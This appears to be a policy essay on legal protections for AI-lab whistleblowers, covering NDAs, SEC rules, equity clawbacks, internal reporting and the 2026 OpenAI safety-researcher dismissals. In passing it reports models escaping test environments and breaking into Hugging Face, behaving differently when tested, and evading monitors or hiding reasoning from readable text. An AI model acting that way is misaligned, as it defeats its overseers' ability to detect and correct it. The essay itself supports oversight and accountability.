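OpenAI's agreements came before the SEC in July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a formal complaint and a later letter to the agency's chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News. A month later, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Sam Altman for the revised agreements and a record of every request since 2023 from staff who wanted to disclose information to federal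 authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. Under Rule 21F-17, nobody should have needed the company's permission to report a possible securities violation to the SEC.

OpenAI responded to the complaint by saying that its whistleblower policy protected such reports. The payments company Block had made a similar argument about its code of conduct the year before. Legal experts told Fortune (2023) that the exception belongs in the employment contract itself. They have a good point, because an employee worried about a lawsuit will look at what she signed, and a policy elsewhere may not reassure her. The outcome of the OpenAI complaint is not publicly known.

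Like the act it is based on, the rule covers only securities law, so it would not help an employee who wanted to warn the Attorney General about a dangerous test.

The SEC has brought fewer enforcement actions overall. It brought 583 in fiscal 2024 and 456 in 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*. The SEC (2026) counted 348 in the year to September 2026, a fall of 40% in two years. Cases about silencing terms may not have fallen at the same rate, but the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives no figure for them.

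Some lawyers also doubt that Congress gave the SEC the power to make the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) notes that a federal court in New York rejected a challenge. Since then, the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, so a company might have a better chance with the argument today.

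### How much an unenforceable clause deters

Supporters of a similar rule for AI rely heavily on GAO's finding that even an unenforceable NDA can deter people from reporting. The finding comes from interviews with six organisations that advise employers or whistleblowers. Most said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage reports. GAO did not measure how often this happens, and some of the organisations exist to help whistleblowers, so they mostly meet people who have had trouble.

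FTC officials gave more direct evidence, telling GAO that some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate, or had limited their cooperation, because of an NDA. Others had helped only after notifying the company under investigation, as some NDAs require, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. At a frontier developer, that notice might also give managers time to work out which of their few safety testers was talking. One specialist added that people fear being shut out of their field, a serious concern for researchers whose skills only a handful of companies can fully use.

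Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to write a version of Rule 21F-17 into the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate bill already prevents an NDA from defeating a whistleblower's claim, but their amendment would also forbid an employer to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected reports. It would cover imposing or keeping any agreement that an employee could reasonably read as prohibiting such reports. A statutory ban would also remove the doubt about an agency's power to impose one. A company might object that "discourage" is too loose, since every NDA discourages someone, but it could protect itself fairly easily by adding a clear exception for protected reports to its contracts.

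US labour law has already taken a similar approach to severance. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a hospital had offered severance pay to staff it was letting go, with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' right to act together, held that merely offering such terms was unlawful because they would discourage employees from using their rights under labour law, including the right to help former colleagues. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the Board's wider reasoning.

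In February 2025 the Board's top lawyer withdrew guidance that read *McLaren Macomb* broadly, but only the Board or a court can overturn the decision itself. It is unconfirmed whether the Board has revisited the decision since December 2025, when it regained enough members to issue rulings. Even read broadly, the decision gives limited help to senior AI researchers, because the law generally excludes supervisors and managers. The decision also protects talk about working conditions more clearly than warnings about what a model might do to the public.

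### Giving trade secrets to an official

A company can also sue someone for revealing trade secrets, even if she hasn't signed an NDA. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include it in a court filing under seal. According to Whistleblower Network News, the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers believed the company's agreements might have violated this act, among other laws.

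Employers have a financial reason to tell staff about the immunity. If a company leaves the required notice out of a confidentiality agreement and later sues an employee who signed it under the act, it can't recover extra damages or its legal fees from that employee. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose, so the rule also covers people SB 53 leaves out.

The immunity suits a tester who has an internal report showing that her company lied in a document the law required it to publish. She can show the report to a lawyer and then give it to the Attorney General. It is safer for her to take only what she needs, because if she copies a whole project folder to expose one false figure, the company can argue that reporting was not her sole purpose. The act is less useful to the engineer who found a way out of the test environment. She has no immunity if she suspects no violation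 of law, and the act does not cover a call to the hosting company in any case. The act also does not expressly prevent a claim for breach of contract, so she might still need a whistleblower statute to defeat her NDA.

### Treating the loss of equity as retaliation

The federal bills forbid retaliation in general terms, and Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether a court would treat a clawback of shares as retaliation. They propose adding a sentence that names equity clawback as unlawful retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would instead change the remedy by stating that double back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation". The proposals complement each other, since the first would settle whether the company broke the law and the second how much it owes.

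In the earlier example of a tester with a $250,000 salary who was out of work for two years, double back pay came to $1 million before interest. If she would also have received $250,000 a year in shares, counting the shares in back pay would raise the figure to $2 million. Gitau and colleagues think the Senate bill probably allows this already, but they warn that there is little case law. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, the court held that stock options are not "wages".

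Private shares are hard to value because no market sets their price. Suppose a company cancels an engineer's 10,000 vested shares after she reports it. A tax appraisal values them at $150 each, investors paid $250 in the last tender offer, and by the time of the trial the company has listed at $400. Her loss could be $1.5 million, $2.5 million or $4 million. The company will say the lowest figure is fair because she couldn't have sold at the time. She will say she would have held the shares until the listing, but that is easy to claim once the price has risen.

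A court could avoid much of this argument by ordering the company to return the shares themselves. That works well for vested equity but less well for unvested shares, because someone has to decide how long she would have stayed. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting unvested shares vest early, partly to encourage reports. This might pay an engineer for several years of work she would never have done, but it would also remove the company's incentive to dismiss her just before a valuable vesting date.

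Neither proposal would have clearly helped Daniel Kokotajlo when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. He had not yet made a protected disclosure, so threatening his equity would not have been retaliation for one. The ban on impeding reports fits his case better, if the agreement could reasonably have discouraged reports. The sentence about clawbacks may not cover exclusion from a tender offer, because the company takes back no shares. Congress could address this by adding any restriction on selling vested equity to that sentence.

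### What an employer can fairly protect

Companies have strong reasons to keep some information secret. A frontier model's weights can take years of work and enormous spending on computing to produce, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The company can't recall the file once it has spread. A departing researcher also knows training methods that a competitor would pay well for. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's contested dismissals in October 2026 rested on an alleged breach of confidence. A company that could never act on such a breach would find it very hard to protect its models from theft.

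The argument for free bargaining over severance is also reasonable. An employee usually has no right to severance pay, and if she has an ordinary quarrel with her manager, she may prefer six months' salary to the freedom to complain about him online. A law that stopped the company from buying her silence might leave her with less money.

This argument is much weaker when the silence concerns public danger, because the people at risk are not party to the agreement. It also does not justify threatening vested equity. Severance is new money offered in exchange for a promise of silence, whereas a clawback threatens to take away pay the employee has already earned unless she makes that promise.

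The following invented clause goes well beyond what these aims require:

> The Employee will not disclose any information about the Company or say anything that may harm its reputation. She will notify the Company before contacting any authority. If she breaches this agreement, she forfeits her vested shares.

An employee who reads this would reasonably think that she couldn't approach the SEC in confidence, which would very probably breach Rule 21F-17. In California it would also fail to make the required exception for unlawful conduct at work. A narrower version might read:

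> The Employee will not disclose the Company's model weights, source code, unpublished training methods or customer data. Nothing here prevents her from reporting a suspected violation of law, or a danger to public health or safety, to any public authority. She may report in confidence, supply relevant documents and accept any award. Her vested shares and her right to sell them do not depend on this agreement.

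This should be lawful once the notice about trade secrets is added, and the company could still sue someone who sold its model weights. It goes further than most American law requires, because it protects warnings about dangers even when no rule has been broken. It also leaves the employee free to criticise the company in public. The company would mainly lose control over its reputation, which it understandably values but which has little to do with the security of its models.

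Safety test results are harder to classify. A tester who reveals that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 40 of 100 attempts tells competitors very little about how to build the model, but publishing the prompts that defeated its safeguards may help someone misuse it. A well-drafted contract could keep the prompts confidential and let her disclose the result. A few results would still reveal something valuable, such as an ability that no rival has achieved, and a company could reasonably ask her to take those to an official first.

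### Company terms in 2026 and the effect of listing

None of the main developers is known to have adopted a clause that narrow. When OpenAI backed away from its non-disparagement terms in 2024, it made no firm promise about tender offers. Anthropic has said it never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but it did include such terms in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, until it began removing them in June 2024. It conceded that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, although they are common in start-ups' severance agreements.

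Google DeepMind has faced the most recent complaints. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered the DeepMind staff's campaign in November 2026, after the dispute over the clause in London contracts. Google is publicly traded, so its staff can sell vested stock without a tender offer. Their experience suggests that contracts can discourage staff from speaking even when the company doesn't control when they can sell their stock.

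Staff at other developers are moving towards the same position. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has gone public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. About 400 current and former employees had stakes worth more than $100 million, according to Fortune (2026). Once the lock-up after a listing ends, former employees can generally sell on the open market without waiting for the company to invite them to a tender offer. Someone who has sold enough shares can afford a lawyer or a year without work.

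Anthropic applied to go public in October 2026, and its staff may face different restrictions. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that the company was considering special arrangements. AskFuzz, a news aggregator, describes them as compulsory plans that would set the timing, amount and price of employees' share sales in advance. Companies normally limit such plans to top executives and certain finance and legal staff. They would be extended to other employees because even an engineer may know something about a model that would move the share price.

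A fixed schedule for share sales could reduce the company's leverage, because a manager couldn't delay an employee's sale after she criticised a product. That depends on whether the company can cancel or change the schedule, and on what happens when she leaves. She would still have a financial reason to stay silent. If she holds $5 million in shares and her warning cuts the price by a fifth, she loses $1 million even if the company does nothing to her, and her colleagues lose money too.

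Once a company is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers its employees, and the company has to tell investors about serious risks. If Anthropic's managers described a model as secure in a filing when they knew that it had repeatedly escaped its test environment, an engineer could report a possible securities violation to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 would forbid the company to stop her from doing so. She would have to be more careful about telling anyone else. If she gave a friend the unpublished test results and the friend sold shares because of them, both could be investigated for insider trading.

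## Raising concerns inside the company and sharing them with evaluators

An NDA almost never stops an engineer from raising a concern with her own employer, and a warning about an upcoming test is most useful to someone who can cancel it. Her managers may already have the evidence, usually understand it, and can act without waiting for a regulator. Many supporters of whistleblowing therefore want staff to raise concerns internally first, provided the company has a channel that works.

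Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives had the power to act on the warning, but they replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats recounted this exchange, relying on The New York Times.

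OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch, so a replay makes it look more effective than it is. Even so, the result suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness.

### From the first report to the board

A report first has to reach someone who can recognise it as a safety concern. Companies design most hotlines for fraud, harassment and bribery, and the forms have fields for who did what and when. A tester who reports that a model behaves better whenever it detects a test isn't accusing anyone and can't name a broken rule, so a compliance officer may close the case as a technical disagreement. The officer needs either training in reading test logs or help from a trained colleague outside the team that the report concerns.

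If the tester wants to stay anonymous, a good system gives her a case number and a password, so that an investigator can ask her questions without learning her name. An outside firm can run the system, which keeps her visit out of her employer's logs. Neither measure helps much if the test result she attaches identifies her. Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit. If her managers dismiss her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision, and they will answer that they never knew who sent it. A tester who expects trouble might do better to give her name and keep the acknowledgement that her report was received.

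Whoever investigates an employee's complaint should not report to the person it is about. This is fairly easy to arrange when the complaint is that a manager altered a result, because the company can give the case to another department or an outside law firm. It is much harder when the employee objects to a launch that the chief executive has approved, since everyone in senior management has a stake in it. Lawyers only partly solve this problem, because their client is the company and they may advise it to keep their findings even from the employee. An investigator whom the independent directors appoint, and whom only they can dismiss, would be better placed to handle such a complaint.

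Responding quickly to a warning matters as much as investigating it independently. If an engineer warns that a planned test is dangerous, somebody has to be able to postpone the test while the investigator looks into it. Otherwise, the engineer may get a fair hearing only after the damage is done. Neither SB 53's monthly updates nor the EU's deadline for feedback gives the person who receives a report the power to stop anything.

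A company might try to meet a duty of feedback by telling an employee who raised a concern that it has "taken appropriate action". She still won't know whether the problem has been fixed. A useful answer would cover what the investigator checked, what the company changed and, if it changed nothing, why not. If the company gives good reasons for changing nothing, she might even decide that she was wrong, and so avoid risking her career over a mistake.

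Serious cases then have to reach the board in a form that directors can use. Most directors would be alarmed to read that three testers on different teams had each reported the same model evading monitoring, but not to see a quarterly table that lists three closed cases under "research". The reporter also needs a way to write to the directors herself if the investigator does not act on her case.

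### What the companies publish

Outsiders can judge these channels mainly by what the companies publish. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published this Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation and gives staff ways to report concerns other than through their own manager, including an anonymous hotline.

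Anthropic had published less about its procedure but had tied it more closely to AI risk. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in October 2024, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company might be breaking its own safety commitments. Anthropic also promised a way to take reports about that officer's own conduct to a board member. The procedure covered only breaches of the policy, so it did not extend to dangers the policy had overlooked.

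Google, Meta and Microsoft rely largely on company-wide codes of conduct, which provide reporting channels and forbid retaliation. Google's code also covers Google DeepMind. Because the three companies are listed in the United States, their audit committees must also maintain a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting. The companies' public documents therefore show more clearly who handles accounting complaints than who handles complaints about misleading safety tests.

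Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 lets staff use the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wish, to raise concerns about how it applies the framework. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 refers to protection for employees who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, but gives much less detail on how the company would handle a report internally.

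The institute's overall grades that summer were C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, and D for xAI and Meta. It did not grade Microsoft. Whistleblowing was a small part of the assessment, so Anthropic could come first without having published its full policy.

In the same summer, the AI Whistleblower Initiative launched a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. If they did, applicants could compare the policies before accepting a job, and lawyers could find a gap in the protections before it affected an employee. Publishing would give away very little, since a speak-up policy contains no training methods and all staff should already be able to read it, though a company might fear that critics would quote every weakness.

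The campaign has had modest results so far. OpenAI had published its policy before the campaign began, and it is unconfirmed how many of the others have since published a complete one. Law and regulation have probably influenced the companies more. SB 53 requires an internal channel, though not a published policy. All six companies except Meta have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for yearly reminders to staff.

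### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's published policy did not prevent a serious dispute in 2026 over how safety staff may speak. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the allegation that they had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

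All three had worked closely with outsiders. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident independently. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

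Monitorability is how easily people can follow what a model is doing and why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a safety team can search that text for signs that the model plans to cheat or escape. If a new design moves more of the reasoning out of readable text, the team loses one of its best ways to detect such plans. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reported that the three researchers had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

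OpenAI first said that the dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

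More detail came out later in October, though not from OpenAI's public statements. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. An investigator could reasonably ask about disappearing messages, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and the setting doesn't show what anyone wrote.

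The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they had knowingly gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs" in dealing with outsiders. They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model. They argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor.

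Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and he tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni said he had discussed his work on monitorability with directors and senior executives, had checked with his managers throughout and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
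- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found" the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

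OpenAI called its policies clear, whereas the researchers described rules that the company was still writing. Both descriptions could be accurate. A general ban on sharing confidential information may be clear even though nobody has decided which facts about a break-in the company's own auditor should receive, or over which app. In that case, Korbak could have broken the ban while doing what he understood his job required.

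Critics found the timing suspicious. On 12 September, Sam Altman had called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea". Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) notes that the dismissals came two days after the signing. It also quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

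Koch and his co-authors think the episode shows why companies should not police themselves. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. That record is a good reason not to take the company's account on trust, but it does not show what the three researchers sent to anyone or whether any of them broke the company's rules.

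On 29 October the House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. Their deadline was 13 November, and it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI answered.

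OpenAI did not end its work with METR, although the researchers had feared that it would use their dismissal as a reason to do so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes METR among the four outside assessors with which the company signed agreements on 16 November. The researchers' other fear, that evaluators would get much narrower access than Altman had promised, was better founded. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered.

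### What each side would have to prove

None of the three researchers is known to have sued. If they worked in California, their best whistleblower claims would probably rest on SB 53 and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Korbak and Balesni would have a strong argument that they were covered employees under SB 53, since both had helped investigate a model that escaped its developer's control. Wang's work on safety cases also looks like risk assessment.

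A protected disclosure would be harder to identify, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, and METR and Redwood Research are neither. If Korbak proved that OpenAI had told him to speak to METR, he would have a good answer to the charge of misconduct, but that alone would not give him a whistleblower claim, because at-will employment allows dismissal even for a mistaken reason.

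Each of them would therefore need to point to a qualifying warning, most likely one made inside the company. Balesni's discussions with directors and executives might include one. If he had told them that releasing a particular model would create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and had reasonable cause to believe it, SB 53 would probably protect the warning. Arguing in general that companies should agree on monitorable designs probably would not be enough. He would also have to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. If he could show that OpenAI's stated reason was false, a court might infer that the company was hiding the real one.

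OpenAI would then have the heavier burden of proving that it would have dismissed him anyway. Its best evidence would be the documents he shared, a written rule that forbade sharing them, and records of other employees it had dismissed for the same thing. If colleagues had often messaged evaluators similarly and kept their jobs, the defence would look much weaker. The loss of the disappearing messages could hurt either side, since the messages might have contained the leak or shown that there wasn't one.

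Wang's case would depend on simpler records. Email logs should show how long she had the sensitive message open and whether she opened others, and the IT department's record of requests should show whether she had asked for her access to be removed. If these confirm her account, dismissal seems a harsh response to an accident she reported herself. She would still have to connect the dismissal to a protected warning, and the open letter does not identify one.

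OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026 after she had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Her objection would hardly concern a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's protection for warnings of danger would be unlikely to help her. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reported what she reasonably believed was a violation of law, for instance that the product would illegally expose children to sexual material.

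If she had made such a report, the timing of the colleague's discrimination complaint would matter a great deal. A complaint made before she objected to the launch would support OpenAI, while one that surfaced only afterwards, especially at managers' request, would support her.

The public record leaves the central facts of both disputes open:

- what the three researchers sent to METR, Greenblatt or anyone else, and whether it was confidential;
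- what OpenAI's rules on evaluators required at the time, and what the researchers' managers had approved;
- whether the people who decided on the dismissals knew of any protected warning;
- what evidence supported the discrimination complaint, and when the colleague made it;
- how OpenAI had treated other staff who did similar things.

### Where sharing becomes a leak

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that studied how to control future superhuman systems. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, a commentary on that year's disputes, gives his account. He had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed anything sensitive, but OpenAI considered that it still contained confidential information. He had also written an internal memo criticising the company's security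 and believed it had contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied this.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they removed what they thought was sensitive before sharing the rest. Researchers commonly ask for comments in this way, and the people involved often know each other well. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another evaluator, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. But an author is not always the best judge of what is sensitive. A date in a planning document may look harmless to a safety researcher, but a competitor may learn from it when the company expects its next big advance.

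Companies also have a legal reason to be strict about what employees share. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If OpenAI ignored informal sharing with friendly researchers, a rival accused of stealing the same method could argue that the company had never treated it as a secret. This risk justifies requiring a confidentiality agreement before sharing a document outside the company, but it is a poor reason to withhold the document from an evaluator who has signed one.

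Security worries are stronger than they were in 2024. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. After such a case, a security team can't easily tell a researcher who sends a design to a safety expert from one who sends it to a foreign government, particularly if the messages delete themselves. An approved channel would help, because it would give the company a record of what was sent to whom. Staff have more reason to use their own phones if there is no approved channel, or if getting an answer through it takes three weeks.

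Some details are dangerous for anyone to have, such as the engineer's route out of the test environment. People who look for flaws in ordinary software customarily tell the supplier privately and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair the flaw before they publish. This works less well for AI because a developer may have no way to repair the flaw. A model's tendency to deceive its testers can't always be fixed in 90 days, and the public may most need to know about it while it remains unfixed.

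A fourth objection is that colleagues may become less candid with one another. A team deciding whether a model is safe needs people to voice half-formed doubts and argue for positions they may later drop. If they expect someone to forward the notes, they may stop writing things down, and the company will make worse decisions. Korbak and colleagues made nearly the opposite argument, that sudden dismissals frighten staff into silence. Both effects are plausible, but neither side has measured them. A company could reduce both by protecting internal discussion and sharing the evidence with evaluators, who usually need the test results and the final decision more than a record of who had doubts.

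Information is hardest to classify when it is both a safety finding and a commercial secret. Suppose a new training technique makes a model faster but moves much of its reasoning out of readable text. The name of the technique may be worth a great deal to a rival, but everyone the model may affect has an interest in knowing that it is harder to monitor. A company can sometimes disclose the safety finding without naming the technique. According to Koch, OpenAI acknowledged in its paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor. Before a launch, though, even that conclusion may tell a competitor what kind of design is coming.

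### Rules for staff who deal with evaluators

Many of these conflicts are easier to resolve if the information goes to someone who can keep it safe. A cleared recipient is a person or organisation that has agreed to confidentiality terms, has secure systems and knows enough to understand what it receives. Aviation offers a partial model. American pilots can report mistakes and hazards to NASA instead of directly to the regulator that could suspend their licences, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A similar body for AI could receive a complete test log and publish only the danger found in it.

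At present the developer usually chooses the recipient and sets the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they may see. They will study whether models try to undermine alignment or control methods during training, in tests and when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts could be detected.

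OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because, if Apollo finds no sign of a problem but had no access to the training logs, readers can judge how far to rely on the result without OpenAI revealing anything in the logs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and it picked credible partners, but he concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge, which followed a similar one by Anthropic.

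When a company won't share a danger with an evaluator, most proposals, including SB 53 and the federal bills, have employees report it to officials before going public. This limits the harm from a mistaken or malicious report, because an official can check the warning and withhold hazardous details. But it works only if the official can understand the warning in time. An urgent report to an office with no technical staff would keep the company's secrets confidential but do little to protect the people at risk.

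An employee can usually leave some details out of a report, whoever receives it. The engineer who found a route out of the test environment needs to say that the route exists, which systems it reaches and when the test will start. She doesn't need to attach the model's weights or describe how the company trained it. A rule that employees share only the necessary detail would give her a reasonable way to protect herself and make genuine theft easier to recognise. But the rule should allow for honest mistakes. Losing all protection because she included one page too many while trying to prevent a disaster before Monday would be harsh, and fear of that might lead her to send too little to be believed.

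Staff whose job is to deal with evaluators need something more definite. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". A short written authorisation could set out most of this. It would name the evaluator and the employee, and list the systems and documents they may discuss and the messaging service they must use. It would also name a person who can approve anything not on the list, set a deadline for that person to reply, perhaps one working day, and name a second person to ask if the first does not reply. If the company later suspected a breach, it would have to put the allegation in writing and hear the employee's answer before dismissing her, unless it had to cut off access at once to prevent further harm.

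Such a document would probably have settled much of the argument over Korbak by showing whether it covered his messages to METR. It would also have helped OpenAI, which could have pointed to a specific limit he had exceeded instead of a general breach of trust. It would have suited Balesni's work less well, because someone negotiating with several companies can't list every recipient in advance, though he could have had written approval for each document. It would have made no difference to Wang, whose dispute was over an inbox.

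Written authority is limited, however well it is drafted, because the company decides how much to authorise. An employee could follow it and still be unable to tell the evaluator about a test her managers had left out of the document. If she told the evaluator anyway, the document would make it easier to dismiss her. Legislators could address this by letting employees make protected disclosures to evaluators who already work with the company under a confidentiality agreement. The company would have little ground to object to its staff telling those evaluators about a danger, because it would already have trusted them with its secrets.

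## A right to refuse work on moral grounds

If an engineer's managers go ahead with a test despite her warnings, a conscience clause would let her refuse to run it without losing her job or pay. Unlike a whistleblower law, the clause would protect her refusal to do the work rather than the disclosure of information, so her NDA would still limit what she could tell outsiders about her reasons. A whistleblower may carry on with her usual work while an official looks into what she disclosed.

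A developer may object to her work on moral grounds but have no danger or wrongdoing to report. She can accept that a surveillance tool is legal and works well, and still think it wrong to build. In most of the United States, her employer can dismiss her for acting on that belief, because employment is at will.

Some laws protect employees who refuse work because it is illegal or dangerous. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers refusals to take part in illegal activity. New York's general whistleblower law also covers refusals to take part in dangerous practices that employees could report under it. An engineer in New York could therefore decline to run the test that threatened hospitals. Neither law would clearly help someone who objects to a lawful military contract.

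### Rights to refuse in other fields

Conscientious objection began with pacifist religious communities such as the Quakers, according to BYU's *Protecting conscience and conscientious objection*. The US draft law exempts people whose religion leads them to oppose taking part in "war in any form". In *Seeger* (1965) and *Welsh* (1970), the Supreme Court extended the exemption to men whose beliefs were not conventionally religious but played a similar part in their lives. But in *Gillette* (1971), it refused to exempt men who objected only to the war in Vietnam. The same rule would exclude many AI engineers, who often object to one customer or one use rather than to all military work.

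American health care law allows some workers to refuse particular tasks on moral grounds. The Church Amendments, which Congress first passed in 1973, protect staff at certain federally funded institutions who refuse to help with abortions or sterilisations because of "religious beliefs or moral convictions". One provision also covers research that the federal health department funds, so a scientist can decline part of a project without giving a religious reason.

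This is the closest model for AI, but it depends on workers knowing what their work contributes to. A nurse knows which operation she has been asked to attend, but an engineer who makes a general-purpose model 5% faster helps every hospital, bank and army that uses it. The amendments are also hard for an individual to enforce. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse could not sue her hospital under them, which left enforcement to officials.

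Safety law protects some refusals based on physical danger rather than moral objection. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, days after a colleague fell through it and died. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects workers who refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no safe alternative, have no time to call in an inspector and, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the problem. The regulation concerns danger to workers, so it would not protect an engineer who refused to work on a model because it endangered other people.

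Other safety laws protect workers who refuse to put other people in danger. A US truck driver may refuse to drive a vehicle if she reasonably fears that its condition will cause serious injury to her or the public and her employer has not fixed it when asked. British law protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 a tribunal applied this to a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. An AI engineer in London could make much the same argument for refusing to start a test she believed was immediately dangerous to others, but she would struggle to make it about a model that might become dangerous in two years.

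Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives religious staff in the United States fairly strong protection. An employer must accommodate a sincere religious belief unless the burden is "substantial in the overall context of an employer's business", the test the Supreme Court set in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith* (Sargeant and VanFleteren, 2026) adds that employees need not show that others of their faith agree with them. FordHarrison's *Employers should prepare for religious objections to workplace AI use* advises that administrative trouble and temporary workarounds will often fall short of a substantial burden. A developer with thousands of engineers would struggle to show that moving one Quaker off a weapons project met the test. Workers have recently tested the same rule by asking not to use AI tools, but a lawyer quoted in Law360's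 *Popes Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026) expects those claims to "fail miserably".

The Quaker's atheist colleague would have a harder time refusing the same task. Title VII does not cover purely political or social views. Federal regulations extend it to moral beliefs held with the strength of a religious conviction, so a lifelong secular pacifist might qualify, but an engineer who thinks a particular contract has weak safeguards probably would not.

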